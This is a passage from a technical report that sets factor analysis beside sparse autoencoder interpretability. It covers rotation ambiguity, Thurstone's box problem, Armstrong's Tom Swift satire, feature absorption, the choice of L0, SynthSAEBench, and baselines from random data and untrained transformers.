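zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Suppose music has the direction (1, 0) and jazz the direction (0, 1), and a text has strengths 1 and 2, so its activation is (1, 2). With λ = 0.5, the strength of music becomes 2 and the direction of jazz becomes (−0.5, 1). Jazz keeps its strength of 2, so the activation is still (1, 2). Both latents are active on the same texts as before, so their Theorem 3 guarantees only that a large enough SAE identifies when parent and child features are active.

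This ambiguity therefore affects claims about a latent's direction, but not labels that describe when the latent is active. If a researcher steers the model by adding the jazz direction to an activation, this adds only jazz when λ = 0, but also removes some music when λ = 0.5. The researcher cannot tell from the training texts which value of λ is right.

Psychologists face a related difficulty with general and specific abilities. Yang Liu describes six tests in two groups of three. One account of the scores has two factors, one for each group, with a correlation of 0.25. The other has three uncorrelated factors: a general one with loadings of 0.5 on all six tests, and one specific to each group with loadings of 0.87. Both imply the same covariances, so if the scores are normal, no amount of data can distinguish them. Because psychologists find both accounts meaningful, Liu rejected the idea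 that a scientifically meaningful factor is simply one that the data identify.

A third assumption is that each feature has a single direction. Suppose instead that a network represents the hour of the day as a point on a circle, and that all hours are equally common. Like the round cloud, the circle has no natural axes. An SAE that may use two latents at a time can reproduce every point exactly with three directions 120 degrees apart, however they are rotated. If it may use only one latent at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5 per cent of the variance unexplained, again at any rotation. Each of the eight latents would respond to about three hours of the day, and a label such as "early morning" would describe it accurately, but another training run could divide the day at different hours and fit equally well.

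Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. They argue that the patches are identifiable if the approximation is good, the data are dense, and the concepts are distinct and combine in varied ways. These requirements conflict on an evenly filled circle. Using sixteen directions instead of eight reduces the unexplained variance to about 1 per cent, but the cosine between neighbours rises from 0.71 to 0.92, and δ rises with it. The theorem guarantees agreement when the error shrinks while δ stays fixed, which cannot happen here. If some hours are much more common in the text than others, the latents may align with those hours, but their positions then reflect how often each hour appears.

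### Identified axes and causes

Even if all the assumptions hold and the axes are unique, each axis does not necessarily correspond to one thing that produces the data. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the origin of what became known as the sampling theory of ability. On his account, a test draws on a sample of the mind's many small, independent elements rather than measuring a single general ability.

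A short calculation shows why correlations cannot tell the two accounts apart. Let there be N independent elements, each with variance one, and let a test score be the sum of the elements it draws on. If two tests draw at random on shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their variances are Np₁ and Np₂, and they have on average Np₁p₂ elements in common. With many elements, their correlation is therefore close to

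Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model. Two tests that draw on 64 and 49 per cent of the elements have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, so they correlate at 0.56, as vocabulary and reading do in the four-test battery. If the verbal tests sample one pool of elements and the spatial tests another, the loadings have perfect simple structure and varimax finds both axes. Each axis then represents the total of a pool, which need not correspond to any single unit in the mind.

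Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, raised a modern form of this objection in the discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper. Researchers often assume that a factor is a single real quantity that causes the answers to all its items. VanderWeele notes that this assumption has testable consequences and is often false, and that several causal structures are compatible with the same factor model. He also notes that the journal factors do not simply divide into finer ones as more factors are used. With ten factors, the *Annals of Statistics* loads most heavily on the factors for computing and economics, and the *Annals of Probability* on the one for mathematics. With fifty, both journals belong to a new factor for probability and statistics, which splits in two when there are a hundred. VanderWeele regards the factors as interpretable categories, but not as fixed scientific realities.

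The same gap exists in a neural network. Suppose a layer's activations are z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent, rarely active features and d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions. Sparsity identifies d₁ and d₂ correctly. But if the only neuron in the next layer that takes input from these directions has the weights d₁ + d₂, it receives z₁ + z₂ and responds in the same way to either feature. Only this sum affects the rest of the network, and it lies along the 45-degree axis that varimax rejects. Sparsity separates the two features because they seldom appear in the same text. A researcher would have to examine the next layer's weights, or intervene on the activations, to learn that the network does not distinguish them.

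## Tests on data whose true factors are known

Researchers can rarely check the assumptions behind the sparsity theorems in real data. They can also test a method on data made from known causes, by running it without using that knowledge and checking whether it recovers the causes. Factor analysts have done this with boxes, balls and cups of coffee, and SAE researchers do it with artificial activations.

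If a method fails on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions, we have little reason to trust it on real data, which may not satisfy them. Success is weaker evidence, because it carries over only to the extent that the artificial data resemble the real data.

### Thurstone's boxes

Thurstone chose boxes because they are known to have three dimensions. R Documentation's *Box26*, a help page for the statistical software R, distinguishes two data sets known as Thurstone's box problem. For the first, Thurstone made up 20 boxes and calculated 20 quantities from their length x, width y and height z. Nine quantities depend on one dimension (squares, logarithms and exponentials). Another nine depend on two, such as the area xy and the perimeter 2x + 2y of a side. The last two, the volume and the internal diagonal, depend on all three. For the second, his laboratory measured 30 real boxes, and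 he used 26 quantities, including ratios such as x/y.

A quantity that does not depend on height should have a zero loading on the height factor. Across the 20 quantities, 2 × 9 + 9 = 27 of the 60 loadings should therefore be zero. Thurstone extracted three factors, none of which matched a dimension, and then rotated the axes by eye until they corresponded to length, width and height. He succeeded even though the factor model is linear and most of the quantities are nonlinear functions of the dimensions.

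However, Thurstone already knew the three dimensions when he placed the axes. Some later solutions use this knowledge openly. Revelle (2024) wrote a software test based on a published solution in which the analyst specifies which 27 loadings should be zero, and the program rotates the factors to bring those loadings as close to zero as it can. Such a test shows that the data are compatible with the three dimensions, but not that an analyst without the list of zeros would have found those dimensions.

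The 26 quantities are harder to rotate because only x, y and z depend on a single dimension and so lie on an axis. Automatic formulas failed on them for a long time, until analysts gave the most weight to the variables nearest the axes. In *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005) approached the box problem differently, choosing axes that make the factor scores as independent as possible instead of axes that make the loadings simple.

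### Tom Swift's metals

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, imagined an analyst, Tom Swift, who does not know the true factors in his data. Swift works for a metals company and has to classify 63 unfamiliar objects in its basement. He knows some factor analysis but has read nothing about geometry, metallurgy or economics. The objects are solid rectangular boxes, seven made from each of nine metals.

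Swift's staff measure eleven variables: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. The five basic variables are the three dimensions, density and cost per pound. The other six are calculated from them by addition and multiplication. Armstrong drew thickness and width at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4 and length from 1 to 6, with width no less than thickness and length no less than width.

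Swift made the choices that were usual at the time. He computed principal components and kept those with an eigenvalue above one, which means that they explain more variance than a single variable does. He rotated them at right angles, since he believed that basic factors are independent, and interpreted only loadings above 0.70. This left three components, which explained 90.7 per cent of the variance:

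- "Compactness": thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length
- "Intensity": density and cost per pound
- "Shortness": length, internal diagonal and cross-sectional area

The result has three factors instead of five, with width merged into compactness, although it looks clean because every variable has a loading of at least 0.70 on exactly one component. It could also lead to false generalisations. Surface area and volume correlate at 0.97 in these data, so Swift might treat them as interchangeable, but a thin sheet can have the same surface area as a cube and far less volume.

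With four components, Swift would have obtained thickness, width and length separately, though density and cost per pound would still have shared a component. Armstrong argued that Swift had no reason to prefer this solution because he had no theory. When Swift added nine physical properties, such as hardness and melting point, he got five components that explained almost 90 per cent of the variance. He named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

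Armstrong's satire was aimed at real studies, such as one he cites by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, which derived twelve dimensions of national culture, including "bourgeois philistinism", from 72 variables. In the working-paper version, Armstrong admits that analysts, himself included, often tried one variation after another until the factors looked the way they wanted. He advises researchers to write down how many factors they expect, and of what kind, before they analyse the data.

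### Repairing the analysis

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Armstrong had shown the effects of poor choices, not a general failure of factor analysis. They list six faults in Swift's analysis. He used principal components, which do not separate the variance that variables share from the variance specific to each. He relied on the eigenvalue rule, forced the factors to be uncorrelated and ignored loadings below an arbitrary limit. He had only one variable for cost, and many of his variables were not linear functions of the factors.

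Uncorrelated factors were a particularly bad choice, because Armstrong's own rules make the dimensions correlate. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes with these rules and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. Thurstone had let his factors correlate because a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

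Swift's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used a correlation matrix that Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed in 1970. With Swift's procedure, they got nearly the same three components as before. They then used factor analysis proper, with a rotation that allows correlated factors. Two checks on the number of factors, one of them a comparison with random data, pointed to four.

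| Basic variable | Main loadings, Swift's procedure | Main loading, corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.95 on component 1 | 1.06 on factor 1 |
| Width | 0.65 on component 1, 0.54 on component 2 | 1.02 on factor 2 |
| Length | 0.95 on component 2 | 1.06 on factor 3 |
| Density | 0.94 on component 3 | 1.00 on factor 4 |
| Cost per pound | 0.91 on component 3 | 0.75 on factor 4 |

Loadings can exceed one when factors correlate. In the corrected solution, none of the five variables has another loading above 0.12 in absolute value. The three dimensions are now separate, but density and cost per pound still share a factor. Preacher and MacCallum point out that a common factor must influence at least two variables, and Swift had no second measure of cost. The choice of metals may also have contributed, since gold is both the densest and the most expensive of the nine.

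Preacher and MacCallum also knew the true dimensions, and they settled on four factors partly because these were easier to interpret than five. But neither the checks nor the rotation formula used that knowledge, so their success is stronger evidence than Thurstone's. Their success only partly answers Armstrong. Swift could see high explained variance and tidy loadings, but neither showed that his procedure was wrong. Preacher and MacCallum say that his shortcuts work well under some conditions, but that a researcher cannot know beforehand whether those conditions hold.

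### Many small influences

The box data provide a single demonstration with very little noise. In *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) wanted to vary how well the data fit the factor model. They thought real test scores also reflect many small influences that do not interest the researcher. So they built 54 correlation matrices for batteries of twenty tests, using three or seven major factors, 180 minor factors of decreasing size, and a remainder specific to each test. The matrices represent whole populations, so the results contain no sampling error.

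Tucker and colleagues varied the share of each test's variance that came from the major factors. The rest came entirely from the specific remainder (as the factor model assumes), entirely from the minor factors, or half from each. They then extracted factors, rotated both the planted and the extracted ones to match as closely as possible, and measured the match by the congruence coefficient, the cosine of the angle between two columns of loadings. The table gives the square of this coefficient for the worst-matched dimension when there were seven major factors and seven were extracted.

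| Variance from major factors | Rest all specific | Rest half specific, half minor factors | Rest all minor factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 20–80% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 20–40% | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Factor analysis recovers even weak factors almost completely when the model holds exactly, but it can miss one of the seven dimensions entirely when minor factors supply the rest of the variance. Recovery is easier with fewer major factors, and with three the lowest value was 0.70.

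These figures overstate how well factor analysis works, because Tucker and colleagues used the planted factors to guide the rotation. In the worst case, extracting twelve factors instead of seven raised the lowest match from 0.00 to 0.56. But they doubted that an analyst who didn't know the planted factors could separate the seven relevant dimensions from the other five. They concluded that no effort in the analysis can make up for a badly designed study. Their results are also a reason to be cautious about any test, including tests of SAEs, in which the planted data fit the model perfectly.

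### Feature absorption

Researchers plant features for an SAE by choosing a direction for each feature, deciding at random which features are active in each input, and adding up the active directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. The first feature was active in 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others in 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then let the second feature occur only with the first, just as a feature for the word "short" would occur only with a feature for words starting with S. This led to what they call feature absorption, in which the latent for the first feature stayed inactive whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second represented both.

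A two-dimensional example can show why it happens. The feature "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the feature "short" has the direction (0, 1), each with strength one. The token "sun" has only the first feature, so its activation is (1, 0), while the token "short" has both, so its activation is (1, 1).

| | Correct dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
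| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Code for "sun" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) |
| Sum of the code for "short" | 2 | 1.414 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens perfectly, but the second needs only one active latent for "short" and has a lower L1 penalty. At the frequencies in the experiment, the average sum of the code falls from 0.30 to 0.27 per input, so training favours absorption. Latent 1 still looks like a detector for words that start with S, since it is never active on any other word (precision 1), but it misses a fifth of the cases (recall 0.8). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.89.

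The reconstruction is perfect only because the strengths never vary. If "short" sometimes had the activation (1, 0.5), latent 2 alone could not reproduce it, and absorption would make the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Real features presumably vary in strength, so this example alone does not show that absorption occurs in language models. Chanin and colleagues found it there in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. In one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S is inactive on "short", and a latent specific to that word is active instead. Setting the specific latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the latent's component in the "starts with S" direction.

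Later work has looked for the conditions under which this happens and for ways to prevent it. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single latent for a family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. If k members are active and α is the size of each member's difference from the family direction, the changeover comes at a sparsity penalty of

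λ = α²k/(k − 1)

At this value of λ, the loss from using one latent and losing the detail, λ + kα², equals the loss from using k separate latents, kλ. For three members and α = 0.5, that value is 0.375.

A Matryoshka SAE is designed to prevent absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary, so that the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. A later, specific latent therefore cannot take over cases from a general latent among the first few. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a Matryoshka SAE recovered a feature hierarchy planted in the data, and its general latents stayed active whichever specific feature was present. An ordinary SAE trained on the same data mixed the general features into the specific latents.

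### Too few active latents

Researchers also have to choose L0, the average number of latents that may be active. They often treat this choice, which trades sparsity against reconstruction, as a matter of taste. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this view on 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were correlated, and on average 11 were active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

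The training objective rewards these mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had the wrong directions. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, a common way to evaluate SAEs, would therefore have favored the incorrect one.

A simplified case shows why training can mix features when too few latents may be active. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength one often appear together, but only one latent may be active. If that latent points exactly along the first feature, the squared error is 1 when both features are present and 0 when the first is alone. Tilting the latent 10 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.66 when both are present and raises it to only 0.03 when the first is alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general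 version: when L0 is too low, a small change to the correct dictionary can always reduce the expected error. In a test with five features, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, slightly below the true value of 2, and training moved it away. Latents gained positive components of features that tended to occur with their own, and negative components of features that tended not to occur with it. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could, in the same way, contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

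Swift's analysis of the boxes had a similar problem, though this comparison is original to this report. He kept too few components, and width was divided between two of them. But he limited the total number of factors, while L0 limits how many latents are active at once.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. In the planted data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions was lowest at the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this average to guide the choice of L0 for real models. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. At around that L0, the latents also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks, which is evidence for the guide from outside the planted data. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Because the average cosine is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0, Chanin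 and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it to rule out values that are too low, not to find the exact optimum.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Experiments with four or fifty features leave out most of what makes a language model difficult to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 are active in each input. The most common feature is active in about 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest in 0.05 per cent. Hierarchies contain 10,880 of the features. Within them, a specific feature can be active only when its general one is, and features at the same level of a branch are never active together. The other correlations come from a factor model. Each feature has a normally distributed score, the sum of 25 common factors and a remainder, and becomes active when this score passes a threshold.

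Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million artificial activations. None recovered the features perfectly. The best, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect the planted feature it matched best. Logistic regression classifiers reached an average of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers learn from the true labels, which no SAE has, but their scores show that the activations contain the information the SAEs miss.

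Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the true features. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse.

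*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four kinds of SAE on the same benchmark, here with 100 active latents. BatchTopK sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays inactive.

| Kind of SAE | Variance explained | Average best cosine between true and learned features |
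|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Two of these SAEs explain 89 per cent of the variance, close to the figure for Swift's three components, but their average cosine is only about 0.5. The Matryoshka SAE comes last here, although it was the best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so knowing the true features does not settle which kind of SAE is best.

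Researchers can also use planted features to test the measures they apply to real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests such measures on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, a perfect SAE built from the true features, and three deliberately damaged SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. A sound measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

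Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where some features may not be. The failures they found therefore cannot be explained by features that are not fixed directions. One could object that 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately, much as Swift's variables could not reveal a separate factor for cost. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than there are features, and that a good method must cope with this. Their reply justifies the test as a guide to practice, but leaves open how much of the shortfall a better training method could remove with 4,096 latents.

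A perfect score on the benchmark would be harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of its activations to that of Pythia-160M's, and they estimate that its feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchies, because nobody knows these for a language model. They also left out features that lie on a curve, such as the hour of the day. The benchmark does reproduce several known weaknesses of SAEs on real models, including the gap between SAEs and trained classifiers. This is evidence that it captures some of the causes of failure, but weaker evidence that an SAE that passed would also work on a language model, whose activations may contain the equivalent of Tucker and colleagues' minor factors.

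## Tests on random data and untrained networks

A method that recovers planted factors may also report factors where there are none. To check, researchers remove the structure the method is meant to detect and run the method again. If the new result is about as convincing as the one from real data, the original result is weak evidence. Factor analysts have run such tests since the 1960s, using random numbers and randomly generated theories. Interpretability researchers use networks with random weights and SAEs that they prevent from learning.

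### Parallel analysis

Tom Swift kept every component with an eigenvalue above one, meaning that it had more variance than a single test. If tests are uncorrelated in the whole population, all the eigenvalues there equal one. In a sample, some tests correlate by chance, which raises some eigenvalues above one and lowers others below it, so applying Swift's rule produces factors even when the data are pure noise.

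The American psychologist John Horn proposed a remedy in 1965, which later authors called parallel analysis. In its usual form, the analyst generates random scores for the same number of people and tests, computes the eigenvalues, and averages them over many repetitions. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random eigenvalue of the same rank. Suppose that 100 people take ten tests, with these results:

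| Rank | Eigenvalue, real data | Average eigenvalue, random data | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | No |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | No |

Swift would keep three factors, but noise alone produces a third eigenvalue as large as the real one.

Horn tried parallel analysis on 65 ability variables measured on 297 people. It gave nine factors, while the eigenvalue rule gave 16. In random data of this size, the eigenvalues lie roughly between (1 − √(65/297))² = 0.28 and (1 + √(65/297))² = 2.15, by an approximation from random-matrix theory. About 29 of the 65 are above one, so the rule would keep about 29 factors from noise alone.

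### Simple structure in random matrices

Parallel analysis tests the number of factors but not the position of the axes. In 1963, Cattell and Gorsuch asked whether random data can have simple structure. They measured this by the hyperplane count, the number of loadings close to zero, which should be high when each variable depends on few factors.

Random data always have some near-zero loadings. Suppose 20 tests point in random directions in a plane, each of length 0.7, and any loading between −0.1 and 0.1 counts as near zero. Each test then has a 9 per cent chance of a near-zero loading on any given axis, so an arbitrary pair of axes gives three or four such loadings out of 40 on average. An analyst who rotates the axes to maximise the count will find more. A fair baseline therefore has to go through the same rotation procedure as the real data.

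Cattell and Gorsuch compared two random matrices with data on the behaviour of physical balls, known as the "ball problem". After rotation, the ball data had a significantly higher hyperplane count than the random matrices. With the ball data, searches from different starting positions also returned more exactly to the same best position of the axes. The comparison included only one structured data set, but it supports Thurstone's view that simple structure can be a property of the data and not only of the rotation.

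### Procrustes rotation and Guilford's theory

Horn gave a less reassuring demonstration in *On Subjectivity in Factor Analysis* (1967), where he showed that an analyst can obtain meaningful-looking factors from random data. The danger is greatest when the analyst rotates towards an expected answer. Procrustes rotation does this openly. Given a table of loadings Λ and a target table B, it finds the transformation T that minimises

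‖ΛT − B‖²

The name comes from the Greek legend of Procrustes, who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed.

When the factors may correlate, the fit to expect from noise can be calculated from the number of tests, p, and the number of factors, k. The columns of loadings that the analyst can produce form a k-dimensional space inside the p-dimensional space of all columns. In random data this space has a random orientation, so the average squared congruence between a target column and the closest column the analyst can produce is k/p. With 30 tests and ten factors, the average squared congruence is 1/3, which corresponds to a congruence of about 0.58. For a column chosen without knowledge of the target, it would be 1/30, which corresponds to about 0.18. A theory with many narrow abilities needs many factors for its number of tests, so it gets the most support from noise.

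The American psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed a structure-of-intellect model with 120 abilities, one for each combination of five mental operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of product. He devised tests for particular combinations and rotated the factors towards the loadings that the model predicted. In *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, Horn and Knapp (1973) applied this procedure to randomly generated hypotheses, which received about as much support as Guilford's.

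Guilford used targets because he wrote his tests to measure particular abilities, so the hypotheses came before the data. He also thought that automatic rotations such as varimax often produced factors with little psychological meaning. But Procrustes rotation uses the hypothesis to place the axes, so the factors' agreement with the hypothesis is not independent evidence for it. More studies of the same kind do not add such evidence if random hypotheses would succeed in them too. *Thirty Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* was Horn and Knapp's 1974 reply to Guilford.

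Their result showed only that Guilford's method could hardly have rejected his model, not that the model was false. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) put the model to a harder test with covariance structure analysis, the confirmatory method that Jöreskog had developed. The study specified both Guilford's model and a rival in advance and fitted them to seven of Guilford's own data sets. Neither model fitted with the uncorrelated factors that Guilford had used. With correlated factors, Guilford's model fitted better than the rival, but its fit was acceptable in only three of the seven data sets. This was still better than Horn and Knapp's result might suggest.

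### SAEs on untrained transformers

An SAE researcher can randomise the network instead of the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance
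- a model with random weights but the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the weights are the trained ones but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs

A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. In a test called fuzzing, a language model used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

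In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. On measures of reconstruction, too, the randomised models were generally closer to the trained model than to the control. The label scores distinguished trained from randomised models better when the models were small. The randomised 70-million-parameter model had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

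The control is the closest counterpart to Horn's random data, because the inputs have no consistent structure. (This comparison is original to this report.) The fuzzing score passes that test. It fails the harder one because a network with random weights still receives real text. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

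The code z stays the same when the directions change, so an SAE can find a latent for the word "cat" in an untrained network, and the label "cat" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may describe such networks faithfully. They also found, in small experiments, that random layers can make their inputs easier to represent sparsely. They did not establish whether large random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of text or add to it.

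One measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Entropy is zero bits if only one token activates the latent and three bits if eight tokens activate it equally. In trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, since the control also had high entropy. The trained models had both high entropy and accurate labels.

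Reproducibility also separates trained from random networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high label scores for SAEs on both a trained and a random GPT-2, but the features from the random network did not recur when training started from different seeds. The result resembles Cattell and Gorsuch's finding about searches from different starting positions, though this parallel too is original to this report. In their results, the hyperplane count also distinguished structured from random data, whereas SAE label scores often fail to distinguish trained from random networks.

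### When surface features are enough

SAE scores separate trained from random transformers more clearly in chess. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on transformers trained to predict moves from game transcripts. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents classify properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs on a random transformer. On a measure of how well several latents together reconstruct the board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. No single token of a transcript gives the position of a knight, so the network has to compute it. Heap and colleagues suggest a related reason for the difference, which is that the properties that matter in language, unlike those in chess, tend to be sparse in the input already.

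Even in chess, some properties can be predicted without knowing the board. Shi and colleagues report that probes, classifiers trained on a network's activations, scored 0.89 for castling rights on a random transformer, because castling rights correlate with the move number. In the first layer of the trained model, which held little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 for board reconstruction when the score included pieces on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when it excluded them.

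*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such problems are widespread. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported active brain regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this mistake with a randomly initialised BERT, a language model, by correlating many components of its activations with the sentiment of film reviews. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 200 independent tests of noise would produce about ten "significant" correlations.

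Correcting for the number of tests removes those. It does not remove results that are well above chance but no better than a random network's. For these, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to B randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Published tests of circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) use similar reasoning.

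The new baseline changed the result of several standard probing experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names alone predicted about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude. The figure fell to about 38 per cent after random layers, and the final trained layers did clearly better than that. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

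### SAEs with random parts

Randomising the network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. To test what the SAE learned, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions are random and fixed. In another, the encoder weights are. A "soft-frozen" decoder may learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents:

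| SAE | Variance explained | Concept classification from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language people speak there.

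Guessing scores 0.50 on the classification tasks, so the frozen decoder achieved 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A dictionary with 73,728 latents probably contains some that correlate with a concept by chance. Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* somewhat overstates its results when it concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across its models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so small differences were hard to detect. Shi and colleagues add that the biases, the thresholds and any unfrozen weights are still trained. They also note that at the other two sites tested, editing scores were near 0.5 for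 both trained and frozen SAEs, so the test could not separate them.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some feature of the network, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is about thirty times the typical cosine between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it does much worse than the trained SAE on editing.

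Trained SAEs also did markedly better than SAEs with a frozen random decoder in a more demanding intervention test that Shi and colleagues describe. The test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for which GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and checks whether changing a few latents can control this prediction in a specified way. The high scores of frozen SAEs thus cast doubt on particular measures, but do not show that SAE training achieves nothing.

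### Choosing a baseline

Both fields concluded that a score counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the same procedure achieves on a suitable random baseline. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply this rule almost as Horn did. They match latents from image models to concepts that people have annotated, such as a bird's striped belly, and then subtract the score an untrained SAE gets under the same matching procedure.

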